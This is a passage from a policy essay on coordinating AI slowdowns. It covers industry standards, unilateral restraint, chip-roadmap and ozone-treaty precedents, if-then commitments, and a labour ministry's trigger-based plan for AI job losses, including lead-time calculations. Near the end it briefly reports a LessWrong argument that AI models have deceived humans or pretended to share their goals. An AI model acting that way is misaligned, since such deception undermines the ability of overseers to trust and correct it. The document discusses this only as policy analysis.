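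Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, is more worried about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who could shut it down. The defined administrative process Amodei proposes would give companies some protection. But the more judgement a rule requires, the easier it is to abuse, as the AI Futures Project admits about its own preferred option, a limit on each company's assessed risk. A fixed rule on computing power is cruder but would be harder for an official to use against one disliked company.

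According to Diario TI, OpenAI proposes that companies agree on shared standards among themselves, with no specific role for government. This could work in an assurance game if the companies could check on one another. It would probably fail in a prisoner's dilemma, because companies can't fine their rivals the way a government can. A government also answers to the people who would bear most of the harm from an accident. Companies and outside experts could still supply the measurements, as long as a public body made the final decision.

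### Whether restraint by one side is futile

Critics of unilateral restraint say that rivals will carry on. Google's releases give this view some support. Freedom Bunker reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

Amodei replies that good practices spread because companies compete for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Within days of Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised to match it. But a long delay burdens a company far more than evaluators do, and no rival has yet matched one.

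Restraint by one country is more promising than restraint by one company. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Chinese developers rely heavily on American algorithms and on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

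Racing may not protect America's lead, because American companies can't yet defend their models against theft by a determined government. If they slowed down and used the time to improve security, they might end up further ahead.

These estimates come from a group that favours pacing, and China could advance faster on its own than the group expects. Even if the estimates are right, the United States could slow down alone for at most about a year before it had to speed up again or reach an agreement with China.

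## Designing a coordinated roadmap: steps, triggers and lead times

If the United States slowed AI development for a year, its officials would still have to decide how to use the time. For decades, chipmakers trying to speed up a technology and governments phasing one out under the ozone treaty have both worked from shared plans with targets, dates and regular revisions.

### The chipmakers' roadmap

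A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and designs from many companies at about the same time. A supplier that finishes late delays everyone else, and one that finishes two years early has no buyers. In the early 1990s, American chipmakers and their suppliers began to work out together what each generation would need and when. They put extra research into likely "showstoppers", problems that could delay the whole schedule.

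The first official semiconductor roadmap, in 1994, kept to the historical pace of about one new chip generation every three years (Flamm, 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*). The next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted a two-year interval. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Flamm, who helped shape American policy on the programme as an official, gives the roadmap some of the credit but says fiercer competition also contributed.

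This roadmap is an awkward model for AI because it sped the technology up. According to the ITRS, the roadmap's later international edition, the headline targets were partly meant to offset the caution of its working groups. Flamm reports repeated calls to slow the two-year cycle because of its cost, but no company could easily slow down while its rivals might keep to the schedule. A shared timetable for AI capabilities would probably have the same effect. A roadmap to help society keep up should instead set common dates for safeguards, tests and public services.

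The chipmakers also had legal protection, since an American law from the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited immunity from antitrust suits. But the technology site HEXUS reported that their shared roadmap ended in 2016, when only four companies made leading-edge chips, down from 19 in 2001, and each had its own roadmap. Having few leading AI companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will plan together.

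### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the century. They didn't know whether this would be enough. So Article 6 of the treaty, reproduced in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, requires them to assess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. Panels of scientists and engineers supply the evidence.

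Governments used the reviews to tighten the plan. In 1990 they replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. They could speed up cuts to chemicals already in the treaty without asking every parliament to ratify it again. Poorer countries got an extra ten years and money from a shared fund. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

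The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), but funding is getting tighter. The ozone treaty's technical panel estimated that poorer countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported. Governments agreed on $695 million in November 2026, and nearly half of that was left over from earlier funding, according to a later allAfrica report.

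Most of the conditions that made this treaty work don't exist for AI. Governments can count tonnes of a chemical, and scientists can check the count by sampling the air. Such sampling showed that emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas the treaty now covers, don't match what countries report. AI capability has no such unit, and benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum. Manufacturers could also replace CFCs with other chemicals, whereas the same AI model may take over a clerk's work and help a doctor. The United Nations panel on AI could review the evidence, but no treaty turns its findings into new limits, and no fund helps poorer countries act on them.

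A four-year review would also be far too slow. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double 12 times between reviews.

### Triggers instead of dates

Governments could set dates for cutting CFCs because they controlled the cuts. A labour ministry doesn't control when AI will be able to do office work, but it can tie its actions to events. Such a plan needs an indicator, a threshold, an action authorised in advance, someone required to carry it out, and an expiry date.

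Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes if-then commitments, a kind of promise he helped develop for AI companies. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the "tripwire" if it could give this person, say, a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A company may release such a model only if determined users reliably fail to get this help from it, and it must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal them. If it can't do both, it should neither release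 the model nor keep it.

Nobody can safely test a model on the dangerous task itself, so evaluators use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is unlikely to manage the dangerous task. Developers can also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest the capability is close. The approach appeals to people who disagree about timing, because someone who expects no danger for decades should expect the commitment to require little beyond the tests.

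Karnofsky warns that if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. For those harms, he says, noticing and reacting may work better. Entry-level jobs would probably disappear through thousands of separate decisions not to hire. A labour ministry can't prevent most of those decisions, but triggers can help it react sooner.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to choose the actions. The paper takes an AI capability and its spread as given and considers how society can reduce the harm. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it to limit the initial damage, or remedy the damage afterwards. For example, if criminals use AI to write emails that trick staff into revealing passwords, a company can make staff addresses harder to find, train people to spot the emails, and plant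 false documents among the real ones.

Some researchers argue that adaptation will matter more as training gets cheaper and more developers become able to build a given model. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

In office work, a government could prevent some job losses by giving tax credits to firms that move staff into new roles. It could protect beginners by providing traineeships, so that they could still start a career if firms automated. Unemployment benefits would help people who still lost their jobs.

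### A plan for the labour ministry

Suppose a labour ministry is preparing for AI to take over entry-level office work, such as sorting invoices, drafting routine letters and checking spreadsheets. It first needs to decide what to monitor.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes the unemployment rate as the main trigger, with different measures at about 5%, at about 10% and above historical peaks. The rate is familiar and governments already measure it regularly, but it would barely rise if job losses were concentrated among beginners in the affected occupations. If those beginners make up 2% of the workforce and a quarter of them lose their jobs, unemployment rises by only half a percentage point. Anthropic, whose products could cause some of the losses, also recommends watching wages, underemployment and how many people have left the labour force.

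Benefit claims are more specific. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) links new claims to scores for how exposed claimants' work is to AI. But graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the ministry also needs payroll records to see whether firms have stopped hiring them.

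The ministry's plan might look like this, with thresholds that are only illustrations:

| Stage | What sets it off | What the government does | Who must act | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | Nothing, it starts now | Modernises benefit systems, links payroll and claims records, writes private tests of beginners' office tasks | Statistics office and benefits agency | Review every year |
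| Build | AI passes the capability threshold in two tests running | Sets up traineeships and wage insurance | A named senior official | After two years, unless renewed |
| Open | Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed office jobs is 10% below their peers' for two quarters | Starts the traineeships and wage insurance | Labour minister | When the gap stays under 5% for a year |
| Extend | New claims from office workers are double the usual level for three months | Pays unemployment benefits for longer, from money already set aside | Benefits agency, without a new vote | When claims stay near normal for six months |

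Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic cites American evidence that it gets people back to work and largely pays for itself, but also cites less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. It would therefore help the ministry to evaluate its own version early.

The ministry should check its thresholds against recent data before adopting them. In the United States, the 19% gap that the Stanford economists found would already have triggered the traineeships, although higher interest rates may explain some of the gap. Opening them would not necessarily have been a mistake, because a 22-year-old without work can use a traineeship whatever caused the gap.

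Knowing the cause of job losses matters more for measures that make sense only if AI is responsible, such as slowing its use by firms. Anthropic points out that the pandemic raised unemployment so suddenly that few other explanations were plausible. AI's effect may be less clear, so the ministry should collect comparison data before large losses appear.

### How early the trigger has to be

Suppose the traineeships and wage insurance take 18 months to build, and the length of the office tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. AI will go through 4.5 doublings while the ministry builds, so the tasks will become about 23 times as long. The threshold therefore has to sit at a twenty-third of the level at which workers will need the help:

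trigger level = level at the point of need ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If firms will stop hiring beginners once AI can reliably complete a 40-hour assignment, the ministry has to start preparing when AI can reliably complete one lasting an hour and 46 minutes.

| Lead time | Trigger if capability doubles every four months | Trigger if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 hours | 22 hours |
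| 18 months | 1 hour 46 minutes | 6 hours 44 minutes |
| 24 months | 38 minutes | 3 hours 43 minutes |

If the ministry also needs six months to collect the results and get the money approved, the trigger has to be a 38-minute task, as the last row shows. Most officials would consider that far too early to set up wage insurance.

On METR's programming tasks, the best models' 80% horizon seems to have passed an hour and 46 minutes sometime between February and April 2026. If those tasks are a fair guide to junior programmers' work, a ministry using these numbers should already be building the programme for those workers. It would need its own tests to know whether the same is true of work on invoices and letters.

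The ministry can wait longer if firms adopt AI slowly. If the first job losses always came a year after the capability, the ministry could start six months before the capability arrives instead of 18. But adoption can be slow for years and then sudden, so counting on a full year is risky.

Shortening the work itself is safer. According to Anthropic, many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that couldn't handle the surge in claims during the pandemic, and these states took months to put emergency extensions in place. If the ministry replaces such systems now and drafts its regulations in advance, it may have only six months of work left when the trigger is met. The threshold then rises from under two hours to 14, and the ministry can wait for much better evidence before it commits the money.

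AI companies could help by letting the ministry test their models before release. Three months' notice would reduce an 18-month lead time to 15 months and raise the threshold from 1 hour 46 minutes to about 3 hours.

### Gaining time and correcting mistakes

Staged access gives defenders a powerful model before anyone else can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a limited group, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. Mozilla reported that the model helped it find 271 flaws in Firefox, which it fixed in one release. But the head start was short, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could soon carry out the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview, though less reliably. The benefits agency holds records that attackers want, so it should have staff ready to install fixes as soon as the first group issues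 them.

A regulatory sandbox lets firms try a new product on a limited number of real customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms in it raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than comparable firms. This is good evidence that sandboxes help firms, but it doesn't show that customers were any safer. Our ministry could let a few employers try AI alongside their trainees, provided they report how many trainees they still hire and what those trainees learn.

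Sunset clauses make a law lapse unless legislators renew it. In 2001 Congress put one on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records in terrorism investigations. Congress kept renewing the section until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The deadline forced legislators to vote again, and the new evidence led them to end the bulk collection. The ministry should therefore publish an evaluation of its wage insurance several months before the programme expires.

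A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen largely by lot, could help with questions that no indicator can settle, such as how much displaced workers deserve and whether the state should slow firms down to protect them. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017 and recommended much more liberal laws. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban, and the new law took effect in January 2019. The process took more than two years, partly because Ireland had to change its constitution. A labour ministry should hold its assembly during the groundwork, since one that starts after the job losses will probably report too late.

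### Gamed tests and false alarms

The ministry should keep its office tasks private, so that developers can't train models on them, and replace some of them every six months. The test may still saturate, so the ministry could decide in advance to treat the threshold as crossed once models pass 90% of the tasks, until it has a harder test. Ministers may also be tempted to adjust an inconvenient result, so the statistics office should do the measuring and a different body should pay for the response.

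False alarms would be common even if nobody manipulated the indicators. Suppose a serious shock begins in one year out of ten, and the trigger catches 90% of shocks but also fires in 10% of quiet years. Over 100 years, it would fire 18 times on average, and half of those would be false alarms.

How much false alarms matter depends on the cost of the response they trigger. Suppose a trigger fires 18 times, nine of them before real shocks, and being ready saves $1 billion in each real shock. If preparation costs $50 million each time, the ministry spends $900 million to save $9 billion. If the response costs $1 billion each time, it spends $18 billion to save the same amount. Early, unreliable triggers should therefore start only cheap preparations.

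The ministry could also require two indicators to signal a shock before it spends more. If their errors were independent, the number of false alarms would fall from nine to about one, and the trigger would still catch eight of the ten shocks. In practice, a recession could easily cause false alarms in both indicators at once.

### Old guesses and broken promises

A plan can also lock in a forecast that soon looks wrong. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. A year later he stressed that automating 90% of a job could make people far more productive at the other 10%, and within a month he was more alarmed again, according to Fortune (2026). His company, Anthropic, also admits that AI may advance so fast that some of its economic proposals become inadequate before anyone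 can carry them out.

The ministry should revise its thresholds every six months, much more often than reviews take place under the ozone treaty. But ministers could abuse this by raising a threshold just before AI crosses it. A six-month delay before any loosening takes effect would make this harder, while still letting the ministry tighten a threshold immediately.

The most serious objection is that governments and companies may ignore their triggers. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people in 2020 would have promised to pause if AI deceived humans or pretended to share their goals, and argues that models have since done this or come close. The test is a little unfair, because nobody made that promise in 2020. But companies also abandon promises they did make. In 2024 Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing when its safeguards weren't ready,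 and Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped that pledge.

Writing a trigger into law helps only if legislators want to keep it. In 1985 Congress passed automatic spending cuts that would take effect if the budget deficit exceeded set targets. When the targets became painful, Congress loosened them in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990.

Triggers for giving people money may last longer than triggers for taking it away. Since 1970, the American Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Anthropic says the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass additional emergency extensions. One reason is that the standard trigger requires a state's unemployment rate to be well above its level in the previous two years, so the extra weeks can stop while unemployment is still high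 but no longer rising. Our ministry could avoid this by ending its extended benefits only when claims return to their pre-shock level.
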